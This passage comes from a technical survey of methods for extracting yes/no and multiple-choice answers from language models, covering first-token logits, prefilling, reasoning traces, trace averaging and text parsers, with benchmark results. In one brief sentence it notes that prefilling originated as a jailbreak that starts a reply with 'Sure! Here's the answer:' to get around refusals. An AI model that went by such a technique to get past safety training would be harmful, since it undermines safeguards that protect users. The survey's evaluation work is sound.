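The untrained model's yes/no scores produced a worse ranking than the retriever's on 11 of the 12 tasks, even though the same model improved on the retriever's ranking when it was given all the candidates together. Liu and colleagues suggest that nothing in a general model's training puts scores from separate prompts on a common scale. A model can correctly answer "yes" for two candidates and still give the worse one the higher probability.

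Training seems to help, since a trained reranker with 2 billion parameters beat the untrained 27-billion-parameter model by five points under the same kind of readout. But the models come from different generations and were given different prompts, so training may not explain the whole gap. The small reranker also failed to beat the retriever on these image tasks, although it did beat it on document pages (82.72 against 79.20 on a different measure).

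### What else the first position contains

The margin uses only a few of the tens of thousands of logits in the row. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, tested whether the rest carry useful information. Using a method called linear probing, they trained a linear classifier on the entire row at the first generated position to recognise questions that a vision-language model should not simply answer.

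One task used photographs and questions from blind people, and some of the questions cannot be answered from the photographs. Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each question was answerable. Scoring its replies by the logits of specific answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.755, while the probe reached 0.902 with the same prompt. So the row contained much more information about answerability than the logits of those tokens did, although the probe had also learned from about 20,000 labelled examples.

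Probes on later tokens did gradually worse, which supports reading the first position. The exception was the end-of-text marker, where performance was competitive again.

Some of the success came from the datasets. Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the outputs of CLIP, the older image-and-text model that supplies LLaVA's vision component. This classifier scored 0.862 on the unanswerable questions. On a test of harmful requests, a classifier using only CLIP's representation of the text scored 0.958, compared with 0.970 for the LLaVA probe, because the harmful prompts contained telltale phrases such as "without leaving a trace".

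When trained on questions about 1,000 images, the probe also raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 87.0% to 90.2% on the random split and from 83.7% to 85.3% on the adversarial split. With only 100 images, accuracy on the adversarial split fell to 82.8%. Part of the gain on the random split may come from correcting LLaVA's tendency to say "no" too often, since Yin, Si and Wang got most of the same improvement just by changing close answers to "yes".

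These models date from 2023, but a more recent experiment also found useful information at the start of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions and measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the first content-bearing token. To find it, they skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", so it may come after the first generated position. They take the 100 most likely tokens there, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 and compute

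$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy H is zero when one token has all the probability, which makes φ equal to 1. If all 100 tokens are equally likely, φ is 0.

Averaged over two datasets and three models, φ predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten further answers and measuring how many agree in meaning with the original takes much more computation and reached 0.793. The difference between the two was statistically significant in φ's favor in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the methods as roughly equal. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave 0.700. None of these methods helps with confident errors, where the model gives a wrong answer a high probability.

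The questions asked for names and facts, so the result applies to yes/no questions only by analogy. φ would also be an awkward measure for them. If " Yes" and " No" share all the probability, φ is at least 0.85, its value for an even split. It would also be 0.85 if " Yes" and "Yes" had half each, even though the answer would be certain. It is better to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings first, then measure how far the two-way probability is from 0.5.

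## When the answer does not come first: preambles, prefilling and reasoning

Reading the first generated position works when the reply opens with the answer. Chat models often open with something else, such as "Sure!", "Based on the image" or the asterisks that put the next word in bold. Reasoning models almost always do, because they write out their reasoning first. In all of these cases, a readout that compares only yes with no still returns a label, even though the first position doesn't contain the answer.

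### Misalignment and misinterpretation

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two faults. In misalignment, the most likely first token isn't an answer. In misinterpretation, it looks like an answer but has another role in the sentence, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's examples are multiple-choice letters, but yes and no have the same problem, as in the earlier example "No doubt about it, there is a dog". A reply can also open with "Yes, I can help with that" and then say that there is no dog.

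Suppose a model starts its reply to "Is there a dog in the image?" with "Sure" 90% of the time, "Yes" 3% and "No" 5%. The margin is log(0.03/0.05) = −0.51 and the two-way probability of yes is 0.375, so the readout gives "no". But suppose also that the replies opening with "Sure" go on to say yes 80% of the time and no 20%. Over all replies, the probabilities are then

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.03 + 0.90 \times 0.8 = 0.75, \qquad P(\text{no}) = 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.2 = 0.23$$

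The two-way probability at the first position describes only the 8% of replies that begin with yes or no, and those may not resemble the rest. In this case, the problem can be detected from the low valid mass of 0.08.

Valid mass does not detect misinterpretation. If "No" has a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.03, the valid mass is high, at 0.98, even if most replies that start with "No" continue with "doubt about it" and so mean yes. Detecting this requires looking at what follows the first token.

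Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different second tokens that came after a valid letter. Their figures imply about 42 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. When they wrote the opening of the reply themselves, the number fell to about five. A letter given as an answer usually comes just before a full stop or the end of the reply, so a long list of continuations suggests that some of the letters were the first words of sentences rather than answers. But the count doesn't measure how many replies a readout would have misread.

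### How often the first token and the text disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models that are now several generations old: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each model 414 survey questions about public issues, repeating each question ten times with the options in a different order. For every question, they checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified.

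They also varied the instruction. The loosest version asked the model to select one of the options. Stricter ones told it to give only a single letter, or to start its answer with one. A fourth version showed a sample question ending in "Answer: C".

Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Stricter wording reduced it for five of the six models. Adding a sample question led to more mismatches than the strictest wording for five of the six, apparently because the models copied the sample's answer. With the sample in the prompt, the first-token readout of Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest wording, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

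Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions. Wang and colleagues counted "Refused" as an option when the survey offered it, but a model that declines in its own words may start its reply with "I", and the readout will still return a letter. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject of MMLU, so none of its written replies there were correct.

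The overall MMLU results, with the instruction to give only a single letter, were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from text | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 41.0 | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9 | 66.3 | 9.0% |

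For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods disagreed on 15% of the questions, yet the accuracies differ by less than one point. Most of the disagreements must have cancelled out or involved two wrong answers. With yes/no questions, exactly one of two conflicting answers is right. If the methods disagree on a share m of the questions, and the text is right in a share a of those, then

$$\text{accuracy from text} - \text{accuracy from first token} = m(2a - 1)$$

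When a is one half, the accuracies are equal no matter how large m is. Two readouts with the same accuracy can therefore label many questions differently, and only comparing them question by question will reveal this.

Wang and colleagues also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when they shuffled the options, except with Mixtral. They take this as a sign that written answers are more robust. That is probably true in part, but refusals could also explain some of the difference, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as consistent.

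### Writing the opening for the model

Prefilling deals with misalignment by supplying the preamble. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then read the letters at the next position. The model continues from the inserted words as if it had generated them, so an answer naturally comes next. This adds a few tokens to the prompt.

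They tested eight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice tests. In the table below, the validity rate is the share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the answer letters.

| Model | Average gain over 14 tests | MMLU accuracy, without → with | MMLU validity rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | +1.8 | 62.1 → 63.9 | 37.1% → 55.3% |
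| Qwen-2-7B | +2.4 | 68.9 → 69.1 | 85.9% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.0 | 63.1 → 68.4 | 9.5% → 99.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | +7.3 | 76.4 → 79.7 | 10.7% → 41.2% |
| Gemma-7B | +14.9 | 45.9 → 52.4 | 0.0% → 56.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +25.9 | 33.9 → 72.1 | 0.0% → 99.2% |

Both Gemma models had a validity rate of zero because they always started with "The", as in "The correct answer is". But the highest-scoring letter can still be right when the validity rate is low. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's top token was a valid letter only 2.4% of the time, yet the highest-scoring letter was right 97.1% of the time. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on the same test, and 98.3% with prefilling. So a low validity rate is a reason to check the readout against written answers, but it doesn't show whether the labels are wrong.

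An instruction in the prompt was enough to produce most of Gemma-2-9B's improvement. When Cappelletti and colleagues added "Please answer only with" and the list of options instead of prefilling, the model's average rose by 23.1 points. The same instruction lowered Ministral-8B's average by 4.0 points, while prefilling raised it slightly, so prefilling was safer.

It also improved calibration. For four of the models on four tests, Cappelletti and colleagues computed the adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that uses groups of equal size and includes the probability of every option. This error fell in all 16 cases, for example from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, also fell in all 16. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, got slightly worse in two.

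The paper's results include some losses in accuracy, although it describes the gains as consistent across all models and datasets. Gemma-7B fell from 77.5 to 64.3 on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment; Zephyr-7B fell from 73.0 to 70.8 on the science test OpenBookQA; and Qwen-2-7B fell from 88.3 to 86.1 on MC-TACO, which is about time and events. Prefilling also lowered Ministral-8B's validity rate from 94.3% to 71.5% on Social IQa, a test of social understanding.

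The template may be part of the reason. As printed, it ends in a space, which can leave the prompt in the middle of a token. Cappelletti and colleagues tried nine other wordings, but all end in a space too.

On MathQA and the harder part of the ARC science exam, prefilled answers were less accurate than the models' free replies, which Llama 3.1 70B labelled. These questions require some working, and prefilling makes the model answer before it can do any.

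### Is a prefilled answer the model's own?

In the "Sure" example, the overall probability of yes was an average over different openings. Prefilling replaces that average with the probability of yes after a single opening the researcher chooses. The two are equal only if the opening doesn't affect the answer.

On factual questions this is often roughly true. Across the ten templates, Gemma-7B's accuracy on MMLU had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. On Moral Stories it was 7.1 points, so the wording of the opening clearly influenced the answers on that test. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled answers were about as accurate as free replies on most tests, but they did not compare them question by question, so their results don't show how many individual answers were the same.

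Refusals are a harder problem. Prefilling began as an attack on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" to make it comply with a request it would otherwise decline. A benign template can have the same effect. If Llama 2 7B refuses half of a set of opinion questions, prefilling "My answer is" will probably produce opinions on many of the questions it refused, and reporting those as the opinions users would hear would be misleading.

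In a knowledge test, a refusal is just an obstacle, because we want to know which answer the model favours. If the study is about what the model tells people, a refusal is a result and needs its own category. It then makes sense to generate free replies for a few hundred questions and compare each one with the label obtained by prefilling.

### What comes first in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token of the reasoning to get more varied solutions during training. They found that in mathematical replies this token, not counting spaces or any marker that opens the reasoning, is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To".

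With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the top candidate for this token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth only 0.000013. Kim and No forced each of the top 20 in turn and let the model finish normally. Replies were still correct 85.41% of the time after the twentieth token, compared with 87.69% after the most likely one. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave similar results. For the base version of Gemma 4 31B, before chat training, accuracy depended more on the forced token and fell with lower-ranked ones.

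In these replies, the probability of the first token provides very little information about the answer. A readout that compares "Yes" with "No" at this position compares two unlikely ways to begin a piece of reasoning. The margin might still be informative, as the letters were for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

Forcing some openings may do harm. The twenty candidates included words like "Convert" and "Initially", which leave the answer open, and the model went on to work through the problem. But forcing "Yes" commits the reply to an answer before any working, and prefilling "My answer is" removes the working altogether.

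There are three places to read the answer of such a model: before any reasoning, after all of it, or partway through.

### Before the reasoning

To skip the reasoning, one can insert an empty or very short reasoning block and read the logits at the next position. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used empty blocks with models such as QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They then added the beginning of a data record, up to the quotation mark after "classification", so that the next token had to be the label. The labels were "Safe" and "Unsafe" for one task, and "PASS" and "FAIL" for another, in which the model judged whether an answer was faithful to its source.

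Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, instead filled the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Their models judged whether a passage was relevant to a search query and answered "true" or "false". Suppressing the reasoning improved the ranking for a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason, but it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter version's score on BRIGHT, a set of difficult searches, from 15.6 to 11.6.

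Suppressing the reasoning takes little compute and gives a graded score, but that score measures what the model can do without reasoning. This may be the right thing to measure if the model will run that way in practice, but it can't replace the reasoned answer on problems that take several steps. In Chegini and colleagues' experiments, reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% for the models they had fine-tuned.

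### After the reasoning

The second option is to let the model finish its reasoning, add the same answer prefix and read the next token. Chegini and colleagues used this procedure for their reasoning condition. The resulting label is specific to that reasoning trace and usually matches the one the model would have written. The exact form of the prompt also matters less, since a misplaced space hardly affected accuracy after a chain of thought.

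The readout may follow the last answer mentioned in the trace rather than the argument behind it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found this with small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. Given a finished chain that explicitly stated an answer, the models tended to repeat that answer without retracing the steps. This is harmless when the chain is the model's own and ends in its real conclusion, but it matters in experiments that edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, because leaving the final sentence intact may be enough to keep the answer the same.

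### Partway through

One can force an early answer by cutting the reasoning trace short, closing the reasoning block and adding the answer prefix. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning by Qwen3 models. Averaged over their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average.

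After Datta and colleagues smoothed out short-lived changes, the model's answer before any reasoning matched its answer at every later point on about half of the multiple-choice questions. A typical multiple-choice or numerical trace had about three such changes, in which the forced answer switched and then returned within a few sentences. A single reading partway through can fall within one of them, so reading several neighbouring positions is safer.

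How early the answer settles depends heavily on the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, took 43% to 68%. *Settle* (2026) found that in 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model reached a correct answer early and kept it, at a median of about a fifth of the way through. Identifying that point requires knowing the correct answer and the rest of the trace, so these figures are an upper limit on how much reasoning a program could skip by stopping early.

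*The Last Word Often Wins* reports contrary evidence. When its small Qwen models stopped after the first steps of a GSM8K solution, the final answer was mostly unavailable, and accuracy rose step by step. This is probably because their short solutions consisted mostly of necessary arithmetic, whereas reasoning models spend much of a long trace checking a result they already have.

When a forced early answer matches the final one, this is weaker evidence of an early decision for yes/no questions than for questions with numerical answers. A forced yes or no will match the final answer about half the time even if the model has worked out nothing, while a forced guess at a number will rarely match it by chance.

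Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, provide direct evidence on yes and no. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and required five lines of text ending in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each position before the verdict, without cutting the reply short, they computed

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes phrases}) - \log P(\text{no phrases})$$

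where each term adds up the probabilities of complete phrases that would state that answer. This is the log-sum-exp margin from earlier, applied to whole phrases. They count the preference as settled from the first position where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a two-way probability of 0.88), provided that it never switches sides before the verdict.

On average, the verdict became readable at token 43, and the preference settled 17 tokens earlier. In a second task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict became readable at about token 37 and the preference settled 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. Some of that lead may be chance, because a model that leans towards "yes" from the beginning will appear to have settled early whenever the verdict is yes.

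The margin predicted the model's own verdict rather than the correct answer. On the second task, the model was right 84.4% of the time, but the last preference before the verdict matched the verdict every time. Zhang and colleagues also stress that δ depends on which phrases one scores, so it does not measure belief independently of wording.

Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens can also omit the scores of forced answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with the prefixes that most often made them answer with a letter immediately, and recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most likely tokens. Scores are probably missing more often early in the trace, when the model is less likely to answer with a letter, which could distort comparisons between early and late positions.

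### Why the probability after a trace is near 0 or 1

In an example from Jedidi and colleagues, the query is "how to help a jammed finger" and the passage mainly compares jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning a splint in passing. The model writes that the passage is "somewhat relevant", discusses what the passage leaves out, and ends with "Therefore, the answer is true". The probability of "true" at that point is 0.999. It is 0.810 for the same model with the reasoning suppressed, and 0.374 for a model trained without reasoning.

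The trace already contains the answer when the program reads the label, so the model only has to repeat it. The readout gives P(yes | question, trace), which mostly reflects how clearly the trace states its conclusion. Any uncertainty about the question affected which trace the model wrote, but a single trace does not show that uncertainty.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on vision-language models. They measured how well the probability of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. For Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,900 open questions about images, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. They then masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The score rose to 0.475. Masking the same number of random words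 raised it only to 0.210.

The answers in that experiment were words and short phrases, but the mechanism should apply equally to yes and no. Welch and colleagues also found that longer traces were associated with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation.

Chegini and colleagues tracked the probability of "unsafe" token by token. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over the messages that the model wrongly flagged also climbed steadily.

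This makes it hard to set a strict cut-off. If 2% of harmless messages score 0.99, a filter that may wrongly flag only 1% of them needs a threshold of 0.99 or higher, and it will miss every harmful message that scores below that. With false alarms held to 1%, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning did help in some cases. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, because its reasoning produced few false alarms there.

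The effect also occurs with more than two labels. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 9 and measured how widely it spread its probability over those scores. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 when the model answered directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. Using the mean of the distribution instead of the most likely score therefore helped less after an explanation.

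### Averaging over several traces

Since the doubt lies in which trace the model writes, one way to recover it is to sample several. The overall probability of yes is an average over all possible traces z, which one can estimate from K samples:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{yes} \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{yes} \mid x, z_i)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats reasoning as a hidden step to average over. Suppose that six of eight traces give a probability of 0.99 and the other two give 0.01. Each trace looks almost certain on its own, but the average is 0.745. The standard error of that average is about 0.15, so eight traces are enough to distinguish a doubtful answer from a firm one, but not 0.7 from 0.8.

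*Generative Verifiers* used this average in 2024 to check solutions to mathematics problems, taking the probability of "Yes" after each of several written rationales. Jedidi and colleagues averaged over eight traces, which lowered the jammed-finger passage's score from 0.999 to 0.877. The table gives results for their 7-billion-parameter models. The first two columns of numbers measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well each model ordered the top ten search results. The last column is the share of scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on one set of queries.

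| Readout | MS MARCO (web searches) | BRIGHT (difficult searches) | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason, one trace | 57.4 | 27.8 | almost none |
| Same model, reasoning suppressed | 58.8 | 30.8 | 21.4% |
| Same model, average of eight traces | 59.2 | 30.7 | 20% |
| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 | 11.4% |

Averaging recovered much of the lost performance, but suppressing the reasoning worked about as well and took much less compute. The model that had never learned to reason still did better than both. Ranking passages depends on fine differences in relevance, so the result may not hold for tasks where reasoning makes the answers much more accurate.

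The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 80% of the time on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with images, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. The probability of its answer after one reasoning trace had almost no value for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.011 on Welch and colleagues' scale. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority scored 0.767. Agreement was less useful for recognizing breeds of cats and dogs, where its score fell from 0.525 without reasoning to 0.223 with it. Answers can agree and still be wrong if every trace misreads the image in the same way.

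Chegini and colleagues used only one reasoning trace and averaged the score after reasoning with the score without it. With this average, QwQ-32B caught 79.2% of the unfaithful answers in CovidQA, more than with either score alone.

The way reasoning traces are combined can change the answer. Suppose three traces give yes a probability of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001. A majority vote gives yes, but the average probability is 0.40, which gives no. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) averages the logits to write one shared answer from several traces. Here that would give yes a probability of 0.12, because a single extreme probability can move an average of logits a long way. Only the average of the probabilities estimates how often the model would say yes if it reasoned afresh each time.

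## Parsing yes and no from generated text

A program called a parser can search the model's finished reply for a yes or no instead of reading the logits. This works with interfaces that return no probabilities, and it can find an answer that follows a preamble or long reasoning. The parser has to handle whatever the model writes, and the parser's mistakes count against the model.

### Searching for the words

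The simplest parsers look for the two words in one of four ways:

- Substring search returns "no" if the letters "no" occur anywhere in the reply, and otherwise "yes" if the letters "yes" do.
- First match looks for yes and no as whole words and takes whichever comes first.
- Last match takes whichever comes last.
- Start of string accepts only replies whose first word is yes or no.

LLaVA's scoring script for POPE, *eval pope*, uses another rule. It keeps the text before the first full stop, removes the commas and splits the rest at the spaces. It labels the answer "no" if any piece is exactly "No", "no" or "not", and "yes" otherwise.

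The table applies all five rules to invented replies about whether an object is in a picture. A dash means the rule finds no answer, and bold marks a label that the reply doesn't support.

| Reply | Meaning | Substring | First match | Last match | Start | LLaVA script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, there is a snowboard. | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| You wanted yes or no, so no. | no | no | **yes** | no | – | no |
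| Yes, but it is a toy, so there is no dog. | no | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | no |
| Yes. Wait, that is a fox, so no. | no | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| No. With a dog it would be a yes. | no | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
| It is not true that there is no dog. | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | – | **no** |
| There isn't a dog. | no | – | – | – | – | **yes** |
| Based on the image, there | cut off | – | – | – | – | **yes** |

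Substring search is biased towards "no" because many words contain those letters, including "know", "cannot" and "another". Searching for "yes" first would create a smaller problem with "eyes". First match is biased towards "yes" when a model repeats its instructions, because people nearly always write "yes or no" in that order. Last match suits replies that reason before concluding, but if a token limit cuts the reasoning off, it may return a different answer from the one the model would have reached. Every rule that returns a label misreads the double negative, because reading it correctly requires understanding the sentence.

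LLaVA's script is adequate for LLaVA-1.5, whose replies on POPE all began with " Yes" or " No". With other models, its default of "yes" matters more, because it counts "NO", "No!", a "No" in bold type, an empty reply and "I can't tell" all as "yes". The script also divides by the number of "yes" labels without checking for zero, so it crashes if every label is "no". If every label is "yes", it prints an ordinary-looking F1 of 0.667.

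Some clear answers contain neither "yes" nor "no". *xFinder* (2024), which introduced language models trained to extract answers from replies, lists a question reworded as a statement as one of its answer types. For example, "There is a dog by the fence" can mean yes, but none of the first four rules can detect it.

### Patterns around the answer

A regular expression, a pattern of characters to search for, can require yes or no to come immediately after a phrase such as "answer is", so that a stray "no" elsewhere in the reply doesn't count. But this pattern misses "The answer is clearly no", and it wrongly matches the "no" in "The answer is no longer in doubt: yes".

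The measurements of such patterns come from multiple-choice tests. *ABCD* (2026) describes the patterns used for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. One looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, and a later one takes the last standalone letter in that range. That letter can be the pronoun "I", so a reply ending in "but I am not sure" could be read as choosing option I. In *ABCD*'s own tests, a version of the first pattern matched more than 95% of replies from most models but only about 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting errors such as missing spaces.

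Different extraction rules can also return different answers from the same reply. In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one rule found an answer inside the model's reasoning but missed the formal answer at the end because it contained unexpected characters. Another returned the text of an option instead of its letter. A third took the last letter and returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

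Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared automatic methods with human readers. They collected replies to MMLU questions from eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and four people identified the intended answer in 1,000 of the replies. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. The last row shows the agreement among the human readers.

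| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Worked examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the methods work well when the prompt fixes the format, but less well with free replies and reasoning. On the full set of questions, the regular expressions found no answer in 5.5% of cases with free replies and 8.2% with reasoning, compared with less than 1% under the other two prompts.

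Those misses hid a benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Scoring with regular expressions gave an average accuracy of 57.6% for step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% for a fixed format. With xFinder, the same replies scored 60.3% for step-by-step reasoning and 58.0% for the fixed format.

### A second model as the reader

Another language model can interpret replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no", such as "There is a dog by the fence", and many double negatives. To save money, *Promptception* (2025) tries a regular expression first and sends the reply to GPT-4o mini only if the expression finds no match. This recovers answers the expression misses but doesn't correct wrong matches, because those replies are never sent to GPT-4o mini.

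A second model can also return an answer when the reply has no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, and 1,000 that argued for several options. The larger xFinder model gave the correct output, "no valid answer", for only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers, and the smaller one gave it for less than 1% of each. Arguably, the last line of a contradictory reply should count as its answer, as it might in an exam, but that doesn't settle how to treat a reply that argues for several options.

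The extractor may even solve the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that didn't settle on any option. Under one wording, the smaller xFinder model still picked an option for 96.9% of the MMLU questions, and the larger one for 15.3%. Under the other two wordings, the larger model picked an option for more than half of the questions, and did so more often than the smaller one. Across all three wordings and three sets of questions, the larger model's picks were right 68% to 90% of the time. A model that had failed to answer would have received credit for the extractor's correct answers.

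The risk that the extractor answers the question itself is small on POPE if it sees only text, because it can't check the image. On BoolQ, it could have learned the answer in training. Withholding the question would remove the risk, but the extractor needs the question to tell whether "The team reached the final once and lost" means yes or no.

Extraction is also not necessarily easier than judging. Li and colleagues had the JEV service grade 150 multiple-choice replies in two ways. JEV either judged whether the reply matched a reference answer, or extracted the chosen option without seeing the reference, and a program then compared the two. Direct judging agreed with the existing labels on 91.3% of replies, and extraction on 86.0%. The difference may be due to chance, since with 150 replies the uncertainty ranges from extraction being 14 points worse to 2 points better. GPT-4.1 mini scored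 87.3% with both methods.

### What to do with replies that have no label

Any parser will leave some replies unlabeled, so the evaluation needs a rule for them. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a picture contains an object, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The parser labels 90 replies, giving 36 true positives, 42 true negatives, 6 false positives and 6 false negatives. The other 10 replies are vague. Eight of these are about pictures that do contain the object, because the model gives vague replies when an object is small or half hidden.

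| Treatment of the 10 replies | Questions scored | Accuracy | Yes-rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 100 | 80.0% | 42.0% | 0.783 |
| Count as "yes" | 100 | 86.0% | 52.0% | 0.863 |
| Drop | 90 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 0.857 |
| Count as wrong | 100 | 78.0% | 44.0% | 0.766 |

Labelling the vague replies "no" makes the model appear biased against "yes", although it gave neither answer. Labelling them "yes" raises the yes-rate by ten points and credits the model with eight correct answers it never gave. Dropping them gives the highest accuracy because it removes questions that were hard for this model. It also makes comparisons with other models unreliable, because another model would probably give vague replies to different questions and so be scored on a different set.

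Counting the replies as wrong gives a lower limit. If c replies are correct, u have no label and n is the number of questions, then the accuracy that a perfect reader would find lies in the range

$$\frac{c}{n} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{c+u}{n}$$

provided that the labels on the other replies are right. Here the range is 78% to 88%. Anyone who publishes u along with the score lets readers work this out.

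Results from Molfese and colleagues suggest that the replies a parser misses are correct less often than the replies it reads. With free replies, regular expressions gave an accuracy of 57.8% when misses counted as wrong. Dropping the 5.5% of replies that were missed would raise this to 57.8 / 0.945 = 61.2%, while xFinder gave 59.7%. If the whole difference between 57.8% and 59.7% came from recovered replies, about a third of the missed replies were correct, compared with 61% of the rest. This estimate is rough because xFinder may also have read some of the other replies differently.

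Evaluations commonly count extraction failures as wrong answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does so for its Korean questions, on the grounds that a missing answer partly reflects how well a model follows instructions in that language. After the extraction rules were improved, the failure rate was below 15% for every model. The policy is reasonable for testing how useful a model is, but in a test of knowledge, a failure rate near 15% would leave a range of possible scores nearly 15 percentage points wide.

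Li and colleagues also count invalid outputs as errors, and they report the number of valid outputs next to each accuracy. Qwen3.6 27B returned 4,998 valid outputs out of 5,172. All six of its errors on two sets of easy control questions were invalid outputs, so its score there measured the reliability of the service rather than the model's judgment.

### InstructBLIP on POPE

A parser can also fail on an entire benchmark. In their audit, Jayakumar and Thilak searched up to six tokens of InstructBLIP's text for the first "yes" or "no". This gave an F1 of 0.6667 on all three splits of POPE, the same score as answering "yes" to every question. Reading the answers from the same model's logits gave 0.8183 on the adversarial split, 0.8553 on the popular split and 0.8815 on the random split.

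Jayakumar and Thilak blame the parser, which took its first match from the wrong place because the decoded text didn't begin with the answer token. This is compatible with their equivalence theorem, which covers only the first token. The POPE paper reports ordinary scores for InstructBLIP using text matching, so parsing does not generally fail on that model's replies.

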